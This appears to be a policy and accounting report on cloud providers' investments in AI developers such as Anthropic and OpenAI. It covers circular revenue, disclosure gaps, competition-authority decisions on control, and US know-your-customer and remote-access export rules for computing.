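L records a $208 million expense for the training run but pays $62 million in cash. The other $146 million is a non-cash expense, because L paid for it earlier with shares. Anyone judging how long L can survive needs the cash figure as well as the reported loss.

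By this point, C has reported $146 million in revenue, a $73 million profit on that revenue and a $500 million investment gain. It has spent $473 million and received no cash from L. If L then fails, C has to write off its shares, now carried at $1.5 billion, but it no longer owes L the remaining $454 million of computing. Over the whole deal, C's gains and losses add up to a loss of $473 million, the same amount it spent. However, C may report gains on the deal for several years before the write-off.

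The result also depends on what L's shares were worth at the start. If they were worth only $850 million, subtracting the cash C paid leaves $450 million of shares received for the credits. C's revenue from the credits should then total $450 million, even though their face value is $600 million. An investor that overstates the value of a young developer's shares can therefore overstate its own cloud sales.

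### When circular spending is real revenue

The circular spending in most of the large American deals starts with cash instead of credits. If C had invested the whole $1 billion in cash, and L had promised to spend $600 million of it on C's cloud, C would report the same revenue as L used the machines. Investing in cash can also make the investor's free cash flow, a widely watched number, look better. Amazon defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, so Anthropic's payments to Amazon improve it, but Amazon's purchases of Anthropic shares don't reduce it. The effect was too small to offset the cost of building data centres, and Amazon's free cash flow was still an outflow of $42.4 billion over the year to September 2026.

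Circular revenue is proper under US rules if the supplier delivers a real service at a real price and the customer can be expected to pay. Accountants must consider contracts together when the same parties negotiate them as a package. If the investor pays more for the shares than they are worth, the excess counts as a discount on the computing and reduces its revenue. The supplier also can't record a sale created merely by passing money back and forth. In 2005 Time Warner paid $300 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over round-trip deals in which AOL, its internet business, gave companies the money to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought.

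That comparison doesn't fit AI developers very well. Anthropic needs computing badly enough to pay extra for short-term contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic would have bought vast amounts of computing from someone even if their suppliers hadn't invested in them.

Critics have a better argument about whether the demand will last. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that suppliers were funding almost all of the AI industry's customers. If so, a supplier's sales could fall just as its investments lost value. Nvidia, a frequent target of this criticism, responded that the companies it invests in get most of their revenue and capital from others. Defenders can also point out that supplier finance is ordinary and can fund real purchases, as when carmakers lend money to car buyers.

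The answer differs between the two developers. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as Amazon had invested in it since 2023, so its customers could now pay for much of its computing. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $2.75 billion a quarter, about 6% of Amazon's cloud sales in that quarter, so Amazon's cloud growth doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

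OpenAI relied much more on outside money in 2025, when it had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in expenses. Two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, paid it $303 million and $867 million of that revenue, together about 9% of the total, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. Those payments may well have bought useful services, but they are a weaker sign of demand than sales to companies with no stake in OpenAI.

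Amazon's future sales depend more on customers it funds than its past sales did. At the end of March 2026, Amazon had about $364 billion in long-term contracts not yet recognized as revenue, mostly for its cloud. OpenAI's commitments totaled $138 billion when announced. If nearly all of that was still outstanding, OpenAI, which Amazon also funds, accounted for more than a third of the total.

In September 2025, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, clarified that a supplier receiving shares from a customer as payment must apply the revenue rules to them and value them as of the start of the contract. If Lab L's shares tripled in value before it used its credits, Cloud C would record the gain with its investments, not as cloud revenue. The change applies from 2027 for most companies, though they can adopt it earlier. It covers every industry and leaves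 circular cash deals largely to the existing rules.

SEC staff asked SpaceX about public disclosure of its unfiled agreement with Anthropic, but didn't challenge how SpaceX counted the revenue.

### Ties that only one side names

Cape Fear Advisors found that four of 18 Anthropic relationships were named in both sides' filings, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Eight were named only in Anthropic's filings, and four only in its partners'. The remaining two were named in neither side's filings. One of these is with CoreWeave, which announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release. Cape Fear Advisors put the deal's reported value at $6.8 billion.

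A company generally has to disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and that depends on the company's size. Akamai named Anthropic, whose contract is worth about $1.7 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's revenue. Anthropic's contract with Google is larger, at about $16.5 billion a year, but Alphabet did not name Anthropic, and the contract is only 4% of Alphabet's revenue. So Anthropic's most important suppliers may have the least reason to name it.

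A company's filing can omit a customer's name even when the guarantee involved is very large. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release but wrote "a customer" in its SEC filing.

Who appears in the insider sections of a prospectus also depends on voting shares. The SEC's rules require a company to list holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares and to describe its dealings with them. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares, so neither appears in those sections, even though together they own about 28% of Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't hidden their contracts and investments, which appear elsewhere in the prospectus, but a reader has to piece them together.

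OpenAI's leaked accounts break down its expenses to Microsoft by type, a level of detail that fuller related-party disclosure can provide. Accounting rules can require such disclosure even for a shareholder without votes, if the shareholder can significantly influence the company's management. The company and its auditor have to judge whether an investor meets that test, and outsiders seldom see their reasoning.

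Anthropic's auditor will have to explain some of its hardest judgements in the company's first annual report after the listing. Cape Fear Advisors expects the most difficult areas to include valuing financial instruments that have no market price, accounting for long leases and recognising revenue. Readers would probably learn more about Anthropic's computing from a discussion of those leases than from the size of Amazon's stake.

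### Control of the machines and the model

In accounting, a customer controls the use of rented machines, and the rental counts as a lease, if the customer gets nearly all the benefit of particular machines and decides how and for what purpose to use them. If the provider can swap the machines for others whenever it suits the provider, the contract is usually for a service. If Cloud C set aside 14,000 identified chips for Lab L, and L chose what to run on them, L would control their use in the accounting sense. L would normally record the right to use the chips as an asset and the rent it owes as a debt. C's right to cut L off for not paying wouldn't change that, because accountants regard it as protection for the owner.

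Accounting rules apply a further test when one company sells another's product. A seller that controls a service before the customer receives it counts the whole price as revenue, while an agent counts only its fee. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full dollar when a customer spends a dollar on Claude through a cloud partner, and records the partner's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI treated Microsoft as the main seller on Azure and counted only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar. US rules allow both treatments, depending on factors such as who is responsible for the service and who sets its price. The choice of treatment does not show who directed the training.

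The tests for consolidation and the equity method have even less to do with the training run. They help readers of accounts see whose profits and debts belong together, so they concern power over a whole company's results. Choosing the data for one model, or delaying it by a month, would rarely change the outcome of either test. If Amazon sold all its shares in Anthropic, its accounts would look different the next quarter, but its engineers could still switch off the same machines.

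## What have competition authorities decided about control?

Competition law uses a broader idea of control than accounting does. Competition officials can ask, for example, whether a supply contract lets one company influence another's decisions. In their 2024 and 2025 reviews of the big cloud partnerships, competition authorities never found that the investor controlled the developer. The British authority came closest, concluding in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but it couldn't review the partnership because Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019.

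### What the FTC staff learned

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to answer questions and hand over documents. Under American law the agency can demand this for a study without suspecting anyone of an offence. The companies supplied evidence until September 2024, and the staff published their report in January 2025. They made no legal finding, and they blacked out most prices and names, so readers can often tell only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term.

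The FTC staff found that at least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Another gave the cloud company a say on a subject that the agency redacted. The redaction leaves the importance of that right unclear, because a say over training data would matter far more here than a say over branding. The staff added that the cloud companies used these rights to different extents. The investor Reid Hoffman also sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

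One term effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date and capable as the ones it sold directly. The developer couldn't launch a new model through its own service first or keep a much better version for its own customers.

The documents contradict at least one company's public claim that its investment and the developer's cloud spending commitment were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams. Several companies' internal papers treated the two as linked, and one cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A company's internal list is better evidence than its statement to a newspaper. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required $4 billion of spending over five years, the same amount Amazon had agreed to invest.

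The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company could work in the other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another document mentions the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

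The cloud companies also wanted to improve their chips. Developers tested them and suggested improvements, and one participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for the price. One cloud company wanted to make sure that a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips. Influence over the choice of chips probably affects a training run more than a few shareholder votes would.

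The staff also thought that leaving a cloud partner could be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and the staff found signs that it was still moving them 17 months later. The evidence is a short note on a change to OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, an old model, so the important systems may well have moved much earlier.

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, but two objected to part of it. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, welcomed the description of the deals but dissented from the section on their possible effects on competition. She suggested further study of whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain conditions or design requirements that restrict speech. Such terms could give an investor a say in how a model answers its users. She gave no example from the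 three partnerships.

Andrew Ferguson, the other commissioner who objected, became chair three days later. He kept open a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that the agency had begun in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the investigators were asking about Microsoft's software licences, its data centres, and its decision to cut spending on its own AI projects after the OpenAI deal. If Microsoft made that cut because it had invested in a competitor, customers could lose out from the reduced competition even if Microsoft didn't control OpenAI.

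### The British ladder

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control, or that moves the investor from a lower level to a higher one.

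According to the law firm Travers Smith, a stake above 25% will probably count as material influence, the lowest level of control, and one of 10% to 15% might, depending on the circumstances. The 25% figure comes from company law. A British company needs 75% of the votes cast to pass its most important resolutions, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block them.

An investor may not need shares to control a company. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a commercial agreement can be enough if it makes one company heavily dependent on the other. A cloud provider's contract could therefore give it control, just as its stake could.

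In 2024, the CMA could act on an investor's influence over a developer only if the developer had more than £70 million in UK sales, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. The CMA must also act within four months of the deal, or of learning the important facts if that comes later. These limits affected the outcome of two of the cases below as much as any judgement about power did.

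### Mistral and the dependency test

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA first explained how it would treat computing. Mistral, a French developer, had agreed to use Azure and to offer its best models there. Microsoft had invested €15 million in Mistral's convertible bonds, part of the €120 million that Mistral raised from several investors. If the bonds converted into shares, Microsoft would own less than 1% of Mistral.

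The CMA wrote that a computing contract can give the supplier material influence over a developer if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. The CMA would look at whether the contract was exclusive and whether it limited the developer's freedom in other ways, such as how it sold its technology. It ended the Mistral case because it found that Microsoft lacked material influence. Microsoft's Azure supplied a fairly small part of Mistral's computing, Mistral used other clouds, and Microsoft had no vetoes and no director on Mistral's board.

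Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, argued that the test was so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a big technology company. He had a point. Presumably a developer that buys 20% of its computing from an investor is safe and one that buys all of it isn't, but the CMA never said where between the two dependence becomes too great. The later cases were less alarming for investors than he feared.

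### Two answers about Anthropic

Amazon's case came next, in September 2024. Amazon had invested $4 billion in notes that could convert into nonvoting shares. It was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says that terms like these could amount to material influence, which Amazon denied having.

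The CMA closed this case without deciding the question of control because Anthropic was too small in Britain. Its UK sales were below £70 million, and officials could find no product or service for which the two companies together had a 25% share.

Two months later, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did decide the question of influence, concluding that the partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic. Google had nonvoting shares, no director, and consultation rights much like Amazon's. The CMA reasoned that other investors had the same or similar rights and might not want the same things as Google. It read a large number of internal documents and found plenty of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google.

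The CMA closed the case because it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's supply of computing didn't change that finding, because Anthropic appeared to have arranged its suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Anthropic's UK sales were also too low to meet the sales test, so even if Google had material influence, the CMA could have acted only if the 25% share-of-supply test was met.

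The two decisions together leave a gap: the officials cleared Google partly because Anthropic had another big supplier, Amazon, whose own influence they had left undecided. The argument about other investors is also weaker than it looks, because Amazon and Google both rent computing to Anthropic and make competing models. Even if they disagree about which cloud Anthropic should use, both might prefer it to spend more on computing or charge more for Claude.

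The CMA also learned about Google's consultation rights by accident, when a side letter containing them came to light in April 2024 during the Amazon inquiry. The companies had first signed the letter in October 2022. A public announcement of an investment may leave out the terms that a finding of influence would depend on.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its OpenAI inquiry in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft had helped bring him back, and the CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

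The CMA could review only whether Microsoft had moved to a higher level of control over OpenAI. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft accepted. The CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by the time OpenAI mattered to the British market, the deadline for reviewing that deal had long passed. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, when the $10 billion deal was new, but the CMA again didn't investigate because it thought Microsoft's level of influence hadn't changed.

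OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", which are redacted in the published version, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was then preparing to restructure and needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to tell a regulator how powerful Microsoft was. It had an equally good reason to deny Microsoft's influence a few months earlier, because both companies wanted the inquiry to end. The internal documents are therefore better evidence than either submission.

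The officials concluded from those documents that computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". Microsoft's position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. It is unclear whether Microsoft blocked it, because some of the text is blacked out. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have objected.

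The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events around Altman's firing. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to hire him and his colleagues. But most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign, and Microsoft's part in choosing the new board wasn't decisive.

The officials concluded that Microsoft could strongly influence OpenAI but couldn't determine its policy. OpenAI had found other investors, worked with Microsoft's competitors and arranged to get computing power elsewhere. The officials found that the level of control had not changed, so the case ended. The statement most relevant to a training run may be in the background section, where they write that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue.

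Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI on 21 January 2025, six weeks before the CMA decided the case. The CMA relied on that change and could have decided differently under the old terms. The timing deserves some suspicion, because the parties had 15 months in which to make their partnership look less like control. However, OpenAI badly needed more computing than Microsoft was supplying, which is enough to explain the change.

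Politics may also have played a part. In TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, the campaign group Foxglove accuses the prime minister of letting big technology companies defang the regulator. In January 2025 the government had replaced the CMA's chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. But the decision was less rushed than TechRadar makes it look by noting that it came a day after the inquiry began. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that 4 March was only the formal launch, and that the authority had already invited comments between 8 December 2023 and 3 January 2024.

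| Case | Investor's position | Did the CMA find material influence? | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral, May 2024 | €15 million in bonds, worth less than 1%; small part of Mistral's computing | No | Lack of influence |
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | $4 billion in notes; primary cloud provider | Left undecided | UK sales and market share too small |
| Alphabet–Anthropic, November 2024 | Nonvoting shares and notes; one of several suppliers | No | Lack of influence; UK sales also too small |
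| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | More than $13 billion; exclusive supplier until January 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No move from influence to control |

According to the law firm Linklaters, the CMA did find a merger that it could review in a fifth case. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small developer, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated the team and its know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired, but cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Hiring a developer's staff gave the CMA a firmer basis for a review than paying for a developer's computing did.

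### Why "no merger" doesn't mean "no influence"

The CMA did not assess whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition. Joel Bamford, who signed all four partnership decisions, warned that the result was about jurisdiction and was not a clean bill of health, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported. A headline saying that the CMA "cleared" the companies is therefore easy to misread.

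The rules measure a developer's size at the wrong time for this kind of deal. Investors get their best terms early, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2019, when the developer has little or no revenue and falls below the sales threshold. By the time its sales pass the threshold a few years later, the investor already has its influence, and only an increase to actual control can trigger a review.

Anthropic may now be in the same position. Britain raised its sales threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it would fall below the threshold only if less than 1% of its sales were in Britain. A new deal that gave Amazon material influence for the first time could therefore be open to review. In 2024 the CMA left undecided whether Amazon already had that influence. If Amazon did, a somewhat bigger stake wouldn't be enough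 to allow a review.

Competition authorities can also investigate a restrictive contract or a dominant company without finding a merger. A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the authority consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft, each of which had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. Such rules could make it easier for a developer to leave a cloud provider, regardless of who owns the developer's shares.

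### Brussels and Bonn

The European Commission applies a higher threshold. EU merger law applies when a company gains lasting control of another, meaning the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over its strategic decisions. A right to veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of top managers can be enough, but a right to be consulted isn't.

Dependence on a supplier can also count as control under the EU test, though only in unusual cases. The Commission's guidance gives the example of very important long-term supply agreements, or credit from a supplier, combined with a link such as a shareholding. A compute-for-equity deal fits this description fairly well. Even so, the Commission decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a takeover, Fortune (2024) reported that May. A month later Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed that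 Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control, but said her staff would ask further questions about the effects of the exclusive terms.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office can review investments that give an investor "competitively significant influence", a test closer to the British one than to the EU one. In November 2023, shortly before the firing, the office announced its view on Microsoft and OpenAI. It thought Microsoft had probably gained this influence with its 2019 investment. German law can reach a company with few sales if the deal is worth more than €400 million and the company has substantial operations in Germany. The 2019 deal was large enough, but OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany at the time, so the office could not review it. The office warned that if Microsoft's influence grew, Microsoft might have to notify it.

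The British and German authorities applied different rules and reached almost the same result. Both dated Microsoft's influence to the first billion dollars it invested, much of which seems to have been credits, and both found that they had no jurisdiction over the deal. The finding of early influence is more convincing because two authorities reached it.

### The Justice Department and Google's stake

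The US Justice Department came closer than any merger authority to breaking up a cloud investment, in a case about web search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic.

The department worried that chatbots might one day take users away from Google's search engine. A company that owns part of a potential challenger may gain whichever service users choose, so it may have less reason to compete hard. The department didn't have to argue that Google controlled Anthropic to raise this concern. The concern also applies to nonvoting shares, because they earn the same portion of the profits as voting shares.

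Anthropic opposed the proposal and told the court that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and compete. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It instead asked for advance notice of future AI investments. Anthropic's objection is evidence of how much it valued the money at the time, but it is little help in judging how much influence came with the money. A developer might fight to keep an investor that interferes if losing it would mean having less to spend on chips.

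In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its Anthropic shares and invested far more in the company over the following year.

### Britain's proposed list

The British government plans to limit what the CMA can consider. It consulted on changes until the end of March 2026 and included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026). The CMA can currently weigh any sign of influence. Under the proposal, it could consider only the signs on a closed list, both for material influence and for de facto control, according to JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*.

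The version of the list that Conventus Law described includes votes, board seats, vetoes, confidential information and commercial arrangements. The last two would let the CMA still count an AI developer's dependence on its investor's chips, or the investor's access to its research. If they were removed, most of the evidence in the OpenAI decision would become irrelevant. In its response to the consultation, the CMA called more sweeping changes unnecessary and warned that they could create uncertainty. The government was still analysing the responses when the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote about the bill, and the list could change.

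### Applying the test to Lab L

Cloud C, the investor in the invented case, holds 12% of Lab L in nonvoting stock and supplied 70% of the computing for L's training run. A 12% stake might count as material influence in Britain, but the CMA's guide assumes the shares carry votes. C has no votes and no director on L's board, so its stake gives the CMA very little evidence of material influence.

C's supply of computing is a better argument for material influence. C provides most of the processing for L's main project, and L would forfeit its remaining credits if it left. But L already uses a second provider, C has no exclusive right, and L doesn't need C's consent for anything. L also has enough cash to replace C's part of the run, provided that another cloud has the chips. On these facts the CMA would probably find no material influence, though this is less clear than in Google's case because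 C is L's largest supplier. C's position resembles Amazon's at Anthropic, and no British authority has decided whether Amazon has material influence there.

Small changes to the contract could reverse this result. If L had to do all its training on C's cloud and needed C's permission to sell its model on another cloud, the contract would contain two of the terms that worried officials in the OpenAI case. C would then probably have material influence over L even if it gave back all its shares.

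The CMA would still need a British connection. Suppose L has £20 million of UK sales, well below the £100 million threshold. The Macfarlanes law firm's summary of the current rules lists two other tests that could give the CMA jurisdiction. One is the 25% test, which C and L could meet together if both sell AI models in Britain. The other is a "hybrid" test, in force since January 2025, which applies if C has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, and L does some business in the country. A hyperscaler with more than a third of British cloud spending could meet that test, so a deal similar to Amazon's might qualify for review today despite the sales figure that ended Amazon's case in 2024.

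If the CMA did take the case, it would examine L's commercial policy, including what L sells, to whom, at what price and with which partners. It would have little reason to look at a single training run unless C's influence over that run affected competition. C could delay the run by two months through slow deliveries, and the delay might never appear in a merger decision as long as L remained free to set its own strategy.

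## Who checks the customer when the cloud provider owns part of it?

Governments worried about dangerous models, or about foreign armies training them, want to know what is running on a cloud provider's machines, though merger officials have little need to. The provider is an obvious company to ask. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes a supplier verify who its customer is and who owns that customer, as banks already do. The United States has no general KYC rule for computing. Its existing rules target customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so they require nothing of Amazon when it rents chips to Anthropic.

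### How a check would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for the US government in which a provider has to check any customer whose computing use exceeds a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time, and reviewing it regularly. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the rule would have covered only a handful of models.

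The provider can count a customer's operations from its own bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off a customer that reaches 100% without having passed the checks. In the invented case, Cloud C performs 7 × 10^25 operations for Lab L's run. With a threshold of 10^26, the run would reach 70% and set off only the first warning. C would probably have known about the run much earlier, since customers have to negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

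C would then ask L for its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of L's key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control L). C would check all this against government registers. L would explain in general terms what the computing was for. C would keep records, including those of customers it turned away, and watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

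The last step is to compare L with a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Warning signs could include a place on a US blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. C would report a match to the Commerce Department, which could order C to pause or end the service if L had broken the rules.

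Most of this comes from banking. American banks have to identify their customers and the owners behind them, look harder at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office. Egan and Heim also draw warnings from the history of bank reporting rules. Regulators didn't enforce them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then learned to split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring. A developer could do much the same by dividing a training run among several clouds.

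Providers could catch this by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows, along with cryptographic methods that reveal only the names that appear on both lists.

### What the law requires

The American plans for cloud KYC began with an order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose KYC rules for providers, according to a summary by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It put no duty on the providers themselves. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a plan for reports on foreign customers who train large models.

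The US Commerce Department proposed a single rule covering both customer identification and AI training on 29 January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

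A provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could lead to a large model useful for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider that only rents out machines might plausibly not know what a customer was training, but one that had invested in the developer and had engineers in its teams would struggle to claim ignorance.

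Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The proposal therefore kept its legal basis for identity checks and lost the one for reports on AI training. The proposal doesn't seem to have gone any further. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a July review of the law on remote computing, doesn't mention any such duty.

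Export controls have moved faster, although they had a large gap to close. BIS said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing through the cloud wasn't an export, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could rent thousands of them in another country.

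BIS began to narrow the gap in May 2025. It warned companies that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud, or to help train a model there, if they knew that the model was for a company headquartered in China and would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The guidance listed warning signs but didn't require anyone to identify every customer. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. One condition was that the buyer check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Commerce also sent other agencies a draft of a broader rule on AI chip exports, but withdrew it in March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

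The strongest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether anyone in those places owns them directly or indirectly.

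The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At 40% of peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than a threshold for frontier models would. It also measures how much capacity a customer can use at one time, while Egan and Heim would count total use.

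An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer across several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Moonshot's reported 20,000 Nvidia chips at Alibaba would be about 26 times the limit if they match the H100. If any of them are in a data centre abroad that Alibaba rents from another company, that company now has to apply for a licence.

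Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. American companies are exempt from this part of the rule as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Under the exemption, Microsoft doesn't need a licence to ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, but it still needs to know whether large Chinese customers are using the data centre.

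The rule probably doesn't cover data centres in the United States. BIS describes its targets in one place as "overseas" data centres and in another as data centres "wherever located", but the licence applies to exports and to transfers abroad. A provider that buys chips in the United States, installs them in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company hasn't exported them.

The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. The act would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of controlled chips, but Freshfields points out that it contains no controls, so BIS would have to write them. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version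 defines cloud services too narrowly.

| Measure | Status | Customers it covers | What it asks of a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's KYC proposal, January 2024 | Apparently never finalised | Foreign | Verify identity; report large training runs |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Guidance on existing rules | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | Watch for weapons and military-intelligence uses |
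| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | In force | Remote users of the licensed chips | The Chinese buyer must screen them |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force; open for comment until January 2027 | Companies from China and other embargoed countries | Check ownership; get a licence for large volumes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House | Foreign | Nothing until BIS writes rules |
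| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Introduced in the House | Suspected foreign adversaries | Voluntary reports |

None of these measures makes a provider verify the owners of an American developer. Sanctions law forbids dealing with anyone on the Treasury's blacklist, wherever they live, so providers have a reason to screen all their customers' names, but that is much less than a KYC check. In 2024 California's legislature passed a wider rule, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify customers, including domestic ones, who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, ask about their plans and be able to shut them down.

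### Reporting on your own investment

The big developers are already known, so a KYC rule for domestic customers would be useful mainly for the monitoring and reporting it required. FTC staff found that cloud investors have access to their partners' finances and engineers, which puts them in a good position to do the monitoring. A government inspector would be unlikely to learn as much from an occasional visit.

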